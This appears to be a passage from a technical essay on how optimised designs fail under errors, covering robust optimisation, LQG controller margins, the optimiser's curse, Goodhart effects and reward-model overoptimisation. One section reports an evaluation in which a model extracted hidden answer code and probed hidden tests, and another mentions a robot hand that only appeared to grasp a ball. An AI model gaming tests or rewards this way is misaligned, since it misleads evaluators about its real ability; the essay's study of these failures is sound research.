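An example with two possible events shows when the allocation of protection causes trouble. It is a small case of a model that Doyle and Carlson developed from the forest. One of two events will occur, with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. A designer divides one unit of protection between them, so *r*₁ + *r*₂ = 1, and the loss from an event is 1 divided by the protection against it. The expected cost is

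*p*₁/*r*₁ + *p*₂/*r*₂.

Suppose a fixed amount of protection is divided between two possible events, and the loss from each is 1 divided by its share of the protection. Expected loss is lowest when each share is proportional to the square root of the event's probability. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the best shares are about 0.909 and 0.091, which give an expected loss of 1.20, compared with 2.00 for an equal split. With the best shares, the likely event causes a loss of 1.10 and the unlikely one a loss of 10.95.

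If the two probabilities swap, the optimised split has an expected cost of about 10.85, while the equal split's remains 2.00. But a complete swap is an extreme change, and the optimised split remains better than the equal one until the probability of the unlikely event rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. At 2 percent, its expected cost is 1.30, only slightly above the 1.28 achieved by the best split for that probability.

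The table also includes a compromise, the best split for a designer who thinks the unlikely event's probability might be as high as 5 percent.

| Split of protection | Cost if event 2 has probability 1% | Cost at 5% | Cost at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 and 0.091 (best for 1%) | 1.20 | 1.59 | 10.85 |
| 0.813 and 0.187 (best for 5%) | 1.27 | 1.44 | 5.32 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The compromise costs 6 percent more than the optimum under the expected conditions and about half as much after a swap.

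If the two events are equally likely, the optimal design splits protection equally between them, and its expected loss stays the same even if the probabilities change. The danger comes from matching the design closely to very unequal probabilities. If *p*₂ is one in a million, the best design gives event 2 only about 0.1 percent of the protection, and the equal split becomes the better choice once *p*₂ exceeds 0.1 percent. A designer could easily make a thousandfold error when estimating the probability of an event that has never happened.

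More resources reduce the harm in absolute terms. With ten times as much protection to divide, every cost in the table falls to a tenth, so the optimised design costs 1.09 even after a swap. That is still more than five times the cost of splitting the same budget equally. Being able to change the design later can help even more. If the designer notices the swap and can move the protection in time, the cost returns to 1.20, or 0.12 with the larger budget. But moving a firebreak may take years.

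### Aversion to large losses

Newman and colleagues argue that maximising average yield is a mistake even if the sparks never change and the firebreaks contain no errors. They compare it to repeatedly betting everything on a coin that wins 60 percent of the time and doubles the stake. This strategy gives the highest average wealth, about 38 times the starting amount after 20 rounds, but the gambler has only about a one in 27,000 chance of having any money left.

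They therefore gave the forest designer an objective that penalises large losses more heavily. If a fire burns a share *s* of the forest, the designer's utility is (1 − *s*) raised to the power *α*, divided by *α*. With *α* = 1, the objective is the average yield. With *α* = −1, losing half the forest lowers the utility from −1 to −2, and losing 99 percent lowers it to −100. They call the resulting designs COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations".

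The largest patches in a COLD forest are much smaller, and the total destruction of the forest no longer occurs. On a grid of 128 × 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with *α* = −3 and to 0.888 with *α* = −5, a loss of less than 2 percent in both cases. Newman and colleagues conjecture that smaller patches also limit the damage from gaps in firebreaks and from changed sparks. They warn that risk aversion could reduce the average yield more in other models.

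### Linear programs without slack

Linear programming is a method for choosing the values of several variables to maximise or minimise a weighted sum, called the objective, while keeping other weighted sums, such as the materials or hours used, within limits. The objective changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so a point with room to move in every direction can always be improved by moving in an improving direction until a constraint blocks the way. Moving along that constraint until reaching another may bring further improvement. If a problem has an optimum and its region of allowed solutions has corners, at least one corner is therefore optimal.

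At a corner, some constraints hold with nothing to spare. If the true coefficients differ from the listed ones by small random errors, each of these constraints fails about half the time. With 20 such constraints and independent errors, the chance that they all hold is about one in a million.

Most of these failures would be too small to matter, but a large one can happen when a constraint depends on a small difference between large quantities. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of a chemical, uses 9,990 tonnes itself, and has promised the other 10 to a customer. If output is 0.01 percent lower than planned and use is 0.01 percent higher, the customer receives only about 8 tonnes. If both errors are 0.1 percent, the factory is about 10 tonnes short of what it needs itself and has nothing to deliver.

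A small error can also move the corner itself. The lines *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.001*y* = 2.001 meet at (1, 1). Changing 2.001 to 2.002 moves the meeting point to (0, 2), because the lines are almost parallel. Problems this sensitive to small errors are called ill-conditioned. Gurobi's *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, part of the documentation for a commercial solver, gives the usual rule that a problem with a condition number of 10*ᵏ* can lose up to *k* digits of accuracy. Here the condition number is about 4,000, so an answer could lose three or four digits.

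Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, report a test of how often such errors matter in practice. They used 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs that includes many real applications. Coefficients such as 8.598819 look like measurements of an industrial process, and few measurements are accurate to seven digits. They treated such coefficients as uncertain but left simple fractions and all coefficients in equality constraints unchanged. They solved each problem in the ordinary way, then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent.

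In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of its required value. That is often enough to worry about, though most solutions had no violation that large. Ill-conditioning is much more common. Keil and Jansson, in *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library*, cite a finding by Ordóñez and Freund that 71 percent of the Netlib problems are ill-conditioned. Evidently, a problem can be sensitive in theory without its solution failing badly under small random errors.

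### The price of robust solutions

Robust optimisation requires every constraint to hold for all data within a chosen range. The factory could plan for output 0.1 percent below its listed rate and consumption 0.1 percent above its listed rate. It would then make about 10,020 tonnes instead of 10,000, or 0.2 percent more, and the customer would receive the full 10 tonnes as long as both rates stayed within that range.

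If each coefficient has its own range, the robust version of a linear program is another linear program, which a computer can usually solve easily. This version can be too cautious because it guards against every error taking its worst value at once. If the errors are random and independent, the designer can instead keep a margin of a fixed number of standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, a margin of 5.24 standard deviations keeps the probability of violating a constraint below one in a million. The robust versions of some more complicated problems are NP-hard, so designers use approximations that may be more cautious than necessary.

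For the NETLIB problems, solutions that could withstand errors of 0.1 percent, ten times as large as those in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, describe this as surprising. One likely explanation is that many of these problems have other solutions almost as good as the optimum. An ordinary solver does not favour those with some slack, since slack does not count in its objective.

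Protection reduced performance much more in one of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's engineering examples, an antenna made of 40 rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring so that the antenna is sensitive in a narrow range of directions and nearly insensitive elsewhere. If the weights are exact, the optimal design limits the unwanted signal to 0.018, compared with a wanted signal of about 1. With random errors of up to 0.1 percent in the weights, the largest unwanted signal ranged from 97 to 536 across 100 trials.

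The optimal weights must have been very large for this to happen. Each ring's contribution is at most π times its weight, so an error signal of 536 is possible only if the sizes of the weights add up to at least 170,000. The design worked in theory because these contributions cancelled almost perfectly.

The next table compares ordinary and robust designs. It includes a second antenna design, which minimises the average distance from a target pattern, and a truss, a frame of thin bars that should bend as little as possible under a given load. Lower is better for every measure. The last column shows how the robust designs perform under the same changes.

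| Problem and change | Ordinary design, as planned | Ordinary design, after the change | Robust design, as planned | Robust design, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna, unwanted signal, 2% errors | 0.018 | 2,469 to 11,552 | 0.065 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Antenna, distance from target, 2% errors | 0.014 | 2.9 to 19.6 | 0.025 | about 0.025 |
| Truss, compliance, other loads | 1.000 | over 3,360 | 1.002 | 1.003 |

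The ordinary truss failed because it had almost nothing to resist forces from unplanned directions. A load one hundredth the size of the planned one could produce 17 times as much compliance, a measure of how far a structure gives way, as the planned load did. Making the truss resist loads from any direction, up to a tenth of the planned load, worsened its performance under the planned load by only 0.24 percent.

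The robust antenna in the first row lets through 3.6 times as much unwanted signal as a perfectly built ordinary antenna would. Engineers can't build antennas perfectly, so they could never achieve the ordinary design's figure of 0.018 in practice. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed the robust antenna to withstand errors of 0.1 percent, but it also coped with errors 20 times as large.

### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

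A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and adjusts the system's input, as a thermostat does. If the controller reacts to inaccurate information too strongly or too late, its corrections can make the error grow until the system becomes unstable. Engineers therefore want a margin, meaning that the system should stay stable even if it differs somewhat from their model of it.

The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is an optimal controller that automatically has large stability margins. It minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort, assuming that the system is linear and that the controller can measure its complete state. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) restates the guarantee for each input taken separately. The loop stays stable if the actuator is at least half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit.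 It also stays stable if the signal lags by up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle.

Most controllers have only a few noisy measurements. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller uses a model to estimate the full state from these measurements and feeds the estimate to the regulator. If the model and its description of the noise are correct, LQG achieves the lowest possible expected cost. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

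Doyle proved this with a small unstable system that has one input and one measurement. Let *q* be the weight on errors relative to control effort, and let *σ* be the strength of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. Define *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*). If the actuator is *m* times as strong as the model assumes, the loop can be stable only if

1 − (*d* + *f* − 4)/(2*df*) < *m* < 1 + 1/(*df*).

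With *q* and *σ* both equal to 60, *d* and *f* are both 10, so the system is stable only if *m* lies between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator just over 1 percent stronger than expected makes it unstable. If *q* and *σ* both rise to 9,996, an actuator 0.01 percent stronger than expected is enough to make the system unstable. Even when *q* and *σ* are close to zero, an increase of more than 6.25 percent makes it unstable.

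Large values of *q* and *σ* produce an aggressive controller, which corrects errors quickly and relies heavily on its estimate of the state. That estimate is calculated as if the actuator had exactly the modelled strength. An error in that strength adds nothing to the cost that the designer minimises, so the optimisation leaves no margin for it. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives a similar example for controllers that act at regular time steps and also attributes its fragility to costs that favour very aggressive control. A second version in the paper, in which the system is stable on its own, can become arbitrarily fragile too.

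Doyle proved that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins, but he didn't show that a typical one is fragile. Engineers can calculate each design's margins before using it. In Doyle's own example, the designer can recover nearly all of LQR's margin by tuning the estimator as if very strong disturbances entered only through the actuator. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) recounts that Doyle's result led to much research in the 1980s on restoring margins this way. Tuning for these fictitious disturbances sacrifices some performance under the real ones.

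The problem still arises. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) describes LQG controllers for aligning parts of the LIGO detectors. Every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had a poor phase margin. To address this, the paper adds a constraint from H-infinity control to the LQG problem.

H-infinity control limits the worst amplification at any frequency, whereas LQG minimises an average. Let *S* be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at a given frequency. If *S* never exceeds 2, so that feedback at most doubles a disturbance, a stable loop remains stable when the actuator has anywhere from two thirds to twice its expected strength, or when the signal lags by up to 29 degrees. A designer who includes this limit in the problem therefore gets a known margin for error.

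### Bode's integral

No choice of objective can make *S* small at every frequency. Hendrik Bode described the reason in 1945, in work on amplifiers. For a linear system that is stable without feedback, the logarithm of *S* integrates to zero over all frequencies:

∫ ln *S*(*ω*) d*ω* = 0.

If feedback suppresses disturbances at some frequencies, it must amplify them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere. The result requires the closed loop to be stable and the loop's response to fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency.

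Amplification is smaller when the designer can spread it over a wider band of frequencies. Suppose a controller reduces disturbances tenfold at all frequencies from 0 to 1 radian per second. The integral over this band is −2.3, so the integral over all other frequencies must be +2.3. If the controller spreads this evenly over a band 23 radians per second wide, it amplifies disturbances there by only about 10 percent. If the hardware limits the spread to a band 1 radian per second wide, the amplification is tenfold.

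This limit can produce the same fragility as the two-event example. Suppose feedback affects only two bands of equal width, with 99 percent of the disturbance power in the lower band and 1 percent in the upper one. If *S* is constant in each band, Bode's integral requires its two values to multiply to 1. The best controller cuts power in the lower band about tenfold and raises it about tenfold in the upper band, so total power falls to 20 percent of its level without feedback. If the disturbances then swap bands, the total rises to nearly ten times the level without feedback, which is the same before and after the swap.

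A system that is unstable on its own faces a stricter limit. The integral is then π times the sum of the growth rates of its unstable motions, so amplification must outweigh suppression. If one motion grows at a rate of 1 per second and the hardware works up to 10 radians per second, the geometric mean of *S* across that range must be at least 1.37, even if the controller suppresses nothing. Engineers met this limit with the X-29, an experimental aircraft. They had to relax the usual robustness requirements because its airframe was unstable and its hardware had limited speed.

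Bode's integral applies to every linear feedback controller that meets its conditions, including H-infinity controllers, but it does not cover every way of dealing with disturbances. A sensor can detect a gust before it reaches an aircraft, which feedback from the aircraft's own motion can't do, and a stiffer structure reduces the gust's effect without any feedback.

### Unavoidable trade-offs and missing terms

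A design that is optimal for the expected conditions performs at least as well under them as a more robust one. This doesn't determine how much performance the designer must give up for robustness. In practice, the designer can find out by adding the uncertainty to the objective or the constraints, solving the problem again and comparing the two designs under the expected conditions.

The original designs for the NETLIB problems and the truss were fragile because their objectives left out errors and small unplanned loads. Including these worsened the original objective by about 1 percent or less. Under Bode's integral, however, changing the objective can only move the amplification to other frequencies. To reduce it, an engineer has to change something else, such as the hardware or the sensors. LQG controllers can have both problems. The standard objective ignores errors in the model, and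 an engineer can correct that omission, but an unstable system limits the available margin under any objective.

In many problems, the first small increase in protection hardly raises the expected cost, because the cost curve is almost flat near a smooth minimum, yet it may noticeably reduce the worst loss. In the two-event example, raising *r*₂ from 0.091 to 0.1 cuts the loss from the unlikely event by 9 percent, from 10.95 to 10, and raises the expected cost by less than 0.1 percent. Reducing that loss to 2 would raise the expected cost by 67 percent. This argument does not cover linear programs, whose optima are at corners, where even a small move may raise the cost in proportion to the size of the move.

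Robust designs also depend on assumptions about what might change. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski list choosing a reasonable range of uncertainty as one of the main challenges of their method. The equal split of protection performs well when two known events swap probabilities, but it provides no protection against a third event the designer never considered.

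## What happens when strong search meets an imperfect objective

The antenna and the truss in the previous section failed because conditions differed from those their designers had assumed. A search can also produce a bad result under the expected conditions if its objective is wrong somewhere. Suppose a typing error in the row of nine gives position 7 a height of 9 when its true height is 1. A planner that starts at position 0 and looks four steps ahead goes to position 6 and then to position 7. A one-step climber with the same start does better, but only because it gets stuck at position 2, where the true height is 6, before it reaches the error.

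Some people who worry about advanced AI generalise from cases like this. They argue that a global search needs an objective that is right everywhere, because it considers every solution, while a local search ends near its starting point and needs one that is right only for solutions similar to those people already know. The argument has some force, but local search is not always safe, because many small steps can add up to a long distance and an error may lie close to the start. If the typing error had instead listed position 1 at height 8, when its true height is 4, the climber would have stopped there, while a planner that looked six steps ahead would have gone on to the real peak at position 7.

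### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased (right on average). In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is, on average, 0.85 too high.

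The effect weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. If the three true values are 1 apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

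The options in a large search vary in true value. Suppose each option's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. Because the two have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The highest-scoring option's score is therefore half error on average, however many options the search compares.

| Options compared | Average highest score | Average true value of that option | Average true value of the best option |
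|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More search helps here, because the true value of the choice more than doubles between the first row and the last. The disappointment grows by the same amount. This does no harm to someone who has to pick one of these options anyway, but it matters when there is an alternative. If a safe option is known to be worth 2, the best-looking of 100 options seems much better at 3.55 but is worth less than 2 on average.

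Searching more options can also lower the true value of the one chosen, if some scores are less accurate than others. With 50 options of the kind in the table, the chosen option has a true value of about 1.6 on average. If we add 50 options whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, one of the new options nearly always gets the highest score. That score averages about 7, but the option's true value averages only 0.7.

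Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average before comparing them. With normal distributions, the right factor is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores, which is 1/2 for the accurate options and 1/10 for the others. Choosing by the adjusted scores brings the average true value of the chosen option back to about 1.6. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate such factors from the whole set of scores.

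Shrinkage makes excellent options harder to identify when they can be measured only roughly. For example, an option worth 3 whose measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 gets an adjusted score of 0.3 on average. Shrinkage also requires a fairly accurate estimate of how large the errors are, which is hardest to get when the errors are rare.

### Rare large errors

Suppose a bug gives one option in 1,000 a score of 100, whatever its true value, and the other options behave as in the table. With 10 options, the chosen option is worth 1.08 on average, and with 100 it is worth 1.60. With 1,000 options, the search probably includes a faulty option, and the average drops to 0.84. With 10,000, the search almost always picks a faulty option, so the average is practically zero.

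Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the gain can vanish in the same way without any bug if the errors are heavy-tailed. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. When the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all options as the threshold rises. With sufficiently light-tailed errors, this average rises without limit, provided true values have no upper bound.

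The difference arises because the most likely way to get a very high score depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose an option scores 10 and true values follow a standard normal distribution. If errors follow the same distribution, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. If the density of large errors instead falls as 1/*x*⁴, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. With errors like these, a search that accepts only very high scores mostly finds ordinary options with extreme errors.

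Selecting for high scores can fail even when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which scores are exact for options with true values below −1 or above 1, while the rest have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every true value. But an exactly scored option needs a true value of 10 to score 10, and such options are far rarer than mediocre ones with errors of about 9. The gain in true value therefore again vanishes as the threshold rises.

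### What an objective leaves out

The errors so far were random, but an objective can also be systematically wrong because it leaves out something its user cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100 because attention and screen space are limited. Advertising revenue and engagement quality are the easiest to measure, so the system maximises only those two.

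Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the system starts with low revenue and engagement and high diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score the system maximises | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first half of the optimisation raises both the score and the true value. The last step raises the score by 0.14 but lowers the true value by 1.86. An optimiser that got stuck at the second row would have reached the best possible outcome.

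Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that qualities omitted from the objective end at their minimum whenever the optimiser settles at the highest possible score. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. The proof assumes that the user always wants more of every quality, that the qualities share resources, and that the optimiser can lower any quality without lowering the others. The last assumption fails if, for example, good engagement can't exist without a healthy community.

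A large loss requires two more conditions. First, a quality left out of the objective must be able to fall very low, which the floor at zero prevents in the example. Second, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. If revenue and diversity only had to add up to 10 and the user valued them equally, the system could trade all the diversity for revenue without making the user worse off.

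One remedy is to forbid changes to the omitted qualities. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but in the example there would be no gain, because diversity and well-being are already so high that revenue and engagement cannot rise unless they fall. It is also hard to tell a system to leave many qualities unchanged when nobody has listed them. Another remedy is to change the objective as the situation changes, so that it always covers the qualities where a small improvement is worth most. In the example, the designers would let the system raise revenue and engagement to 5 and then stop it. This works only if the system wastes nothing along the way and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

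### Planning further than the model allows

A planner scores each sequence of steps with its model, so an error in the model becomes an error in the objective. The more sequences the planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one because an error inflated its score, as in the lookahead pathology of two-player games.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or follow one of several paths, with two choices at each step. All the paths are worthless, but for each one, the agent's model has a 5 percent chance of wrongly predicting a reward of 10 at the end. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares 4 paths and gives up the certain reward 19 percent of the time. One that looks five steps ahead compares 32 paths and gives it up 81 percent of the time. If more data reduced the error rate to 0.1 percent, the five-step planner would make this mistake only 3 percent of the time.

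The best planning horizon depends on how accurate the model is. With an exact model, a shorter horizon gives worse plans because it misses real rewards that are further away. With a model estimated from data, planning over a horizon shorter than the true one can give a better policy, even with unlimited computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues show this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) and explain the trade-off with learning theory.

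Recent experiments fit this account. *HaM-World* (2026) varies only the planning horizon of a trained system on four control tasks. The best horizon for each task was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 percent lower than at the usual six, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The planner observed the real state and planned again after every step, so it never carried out a long plan unchecked.

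A planner could avoid the problem by looking further ahead only where its model is reliable. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trains a system to estimate how its model's errors add up from each state and sets the planning horizon accordingly. The paper reports that this system learns significantly more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. But the system also learns its error estimates from experience, so they are least reliable in states it has rarely visited.

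### Over-optimised reward models

Developers who train language models on human preferences can't ask people to judge every answer, so they collect comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to score higher on the reward model, or have it write *n* answers and keep the highest-scoring one. The reward model is a proxy for the true objective, which is what people prefer.

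Researchers measure how far this moves the language model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of answer *x* after and before optimisation. Keeping the best of *n* answers gives a divergence of about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the divergence grows. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised answers against those. The large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the gain followed

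*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and is gone at twice that distance. If the peak came at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers, the whole gain would disappear at 16, which takes about 24 million.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the true value would keep rising with the score.

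Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between its predicted and actual reward was about the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable system always exploits its objective more. However, the evidence covers only two model sizes, and neither model was powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

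The problem remains when training doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that adjust the language model directly from comparisons, and found a similar rise and fall in quality as judged by GPT-4.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, where rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the gain can't exceed

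*σ*√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37 percent.

To test the dependence on *M*, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gain grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The formula describes only the highest gain, not how fast quality falls with further optimisation.

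Reward models could in principle have the heavy-tailed errors that make the gain vanish. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, especially on text written by a language model. They think Gao and colleagues saw a decline anyway because the answers with the largest errors are also worse than average. They could not check every possible answer, and the models they tested were small and from 2024 or earlier.

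### An evaluation with exploitable scoring

Tests of AI models can have the same weakness as reward models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

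The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. If they count as failures, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, it exceeds 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

The case shows how much a model's score can differ from its ability, but one model isn't enough to tell whether stronger models cheat more. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

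### Whether objectives improve along with search

The advances that make a search stronger may also improve its objective, though people who argue that stronger search is more dangerous usually treat the objective as fixed. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, and a planner with more data has a better model and a better estimate of where that model fails. On this view, a capable system would find fewer false peaks and recognise more of those it did find.

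How far this helps depends on whether the errors shrink as fast as the search grows. In the example with the bug, a search of 10,000 options almost always selects an option with a faulty score if one option in 1,000 has one. If better engineering reduces the rate to one in 100,000, this happens about 10 percent of the time. A search ten times as large needs one-tenth the fault rate to keep the risk the same. The formula from Aouad and colleagues implies something similar for reward models. The divergence of best-of-*n* grows with ln *n*, where *n* is the number of answers, and the divergence that the data can support grows with ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Developers can therefore increase the number of answers roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

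Average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether an objective will hold up under more search. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on one task. The version that best predicted the next step was the worst for planning towards distant goals, though the versions also differed in how much history they could use, so the cause is uncertain. If an objective omits a quality people care about, more computation can't correct the omission unless the system has some way to learn that they care about it.

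### Limiting the search, and what that costs

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the language model close to its original behaviour, where the reward model is more reliable. The penalty limits the possible benefit even if the reward model is perfect. With normally distributed rewards, the formula above allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations at a divergence of 2, and doubling that gain requires a divergence of 8. The penalty also discourages unfamiliar answers whether they are good or merely score well.

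With heavy-tailed rewards, the penalty may give no protection. Suppose a language model gives an answer with a reward above 1,000 once in a billion times, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The average reward rises by at least about 10, with a divergence of only 0.15. If rewards above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers, raising that to once in 100,000 increases the average by at least as much, with a divergence of 0.0003. The model still gives its old answers nearly all the time, so the average true quality of its answers hardly changes.

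Capping the reward prevents this, but may remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks. If its reward can't go beyond a fixed range, a large loss gets the same reward as a ruinous one.

Stopping early is simpler, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had about the same effect on true quality as a KL penalty, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Choosing when to stop requires a separate measure of true quality. In the example with the bug, the best number of options to compare is between 100 and 200, but nobody could tell this from the scores alone, because the highest score keeps rising.

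Collecting new comparisons during training can let optimisation go further before the score peaks, because the reward model learns about the language model's new answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final score by an amount proportional to ln *k*, if the other constants stay the same. Each round requires more human judgements, which can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball, and the hand learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp it.

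## Flat and sharp minima, and how trained networks respond to change

A network trained on a sound objective can still perform badly if its weights or inputs change after training. Many researchers have hoped to use the shape of the loss around the minimum where training ended to predict how well a network will handle such changes.

### Measuring sharpness

Suppose the loss near a minimum is *λx*²/2, where *λ* is the curvature. If *λ* is 1,000, moving *x* from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 5. If *λ* is 1, the same move raises it by 0.005. Researchers call a minimum with high curvature sharp and one with low curvature flat.

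The curvature of a real network's loss depends on the direction in which its weights move. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the curvature in the worst direction, while the sum of all the eigenvalues, called the trace, determines the average effect of a random shift. A shift in the worst direction can raise the loss far more than a random shift of the same length. Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in all the others. A shift of length 0.1 raises the loss by 5 in the worst direction but by only about 0.00001 on average in a random one.

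### Generalisation and rescaled weights

In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima correspond to simpler networks, which should do better on new data. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, recount what followed. In 2017, Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with small batches of examples tend to reach flatter minima and make fewer errors on new data than networks trained with large batches. The same year, Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes.

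The two-weight network from earlier shows how this happens. Its loss, (*ab* − 1)²/2, is zero wherever *ab* = 1, and the largest eigenvalue at such a point is *a*² + *b*². This eigenvalue is 2 when both weights are 1, and about 10,000 when *a* is 100 and *b* is 0.01. The network computes the same function with either pair of weights, so it must do equally well on new data.

This objection weakens sharpness as a predictor of accuracy, but sharpness still measures sensitivity to some changes in the weights. Adding 0.01 to *b* raises the product *ab* from 1 to 1.01 if both weights are 1, but from 1 to 2 if *a* is 100 and *b* is 0.01. But raising both weights by 1 percent has the same effect in either case. The sharp setting is therefore more fragile only if the weights are likely to change by a fixed amount rather than by a percentage.

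Petzka and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for rescaling. It multiplies the curvature with respect to one layer's weights by the squared size of those weights. For *b*, the curvature is *a*² and the squared size is *b*², so the product *a*²*b*² is 1 at every minimum.

A simplified version of this measure still depends on how engineers store the weights. A classifier computes a score for each class, and adding the same amount to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that adding the same weights to every class can make the simplified measure arbitrarily large. Setting one class's weights to zero, a common convention, doubles the measure on average compared with centring the weights on zero.

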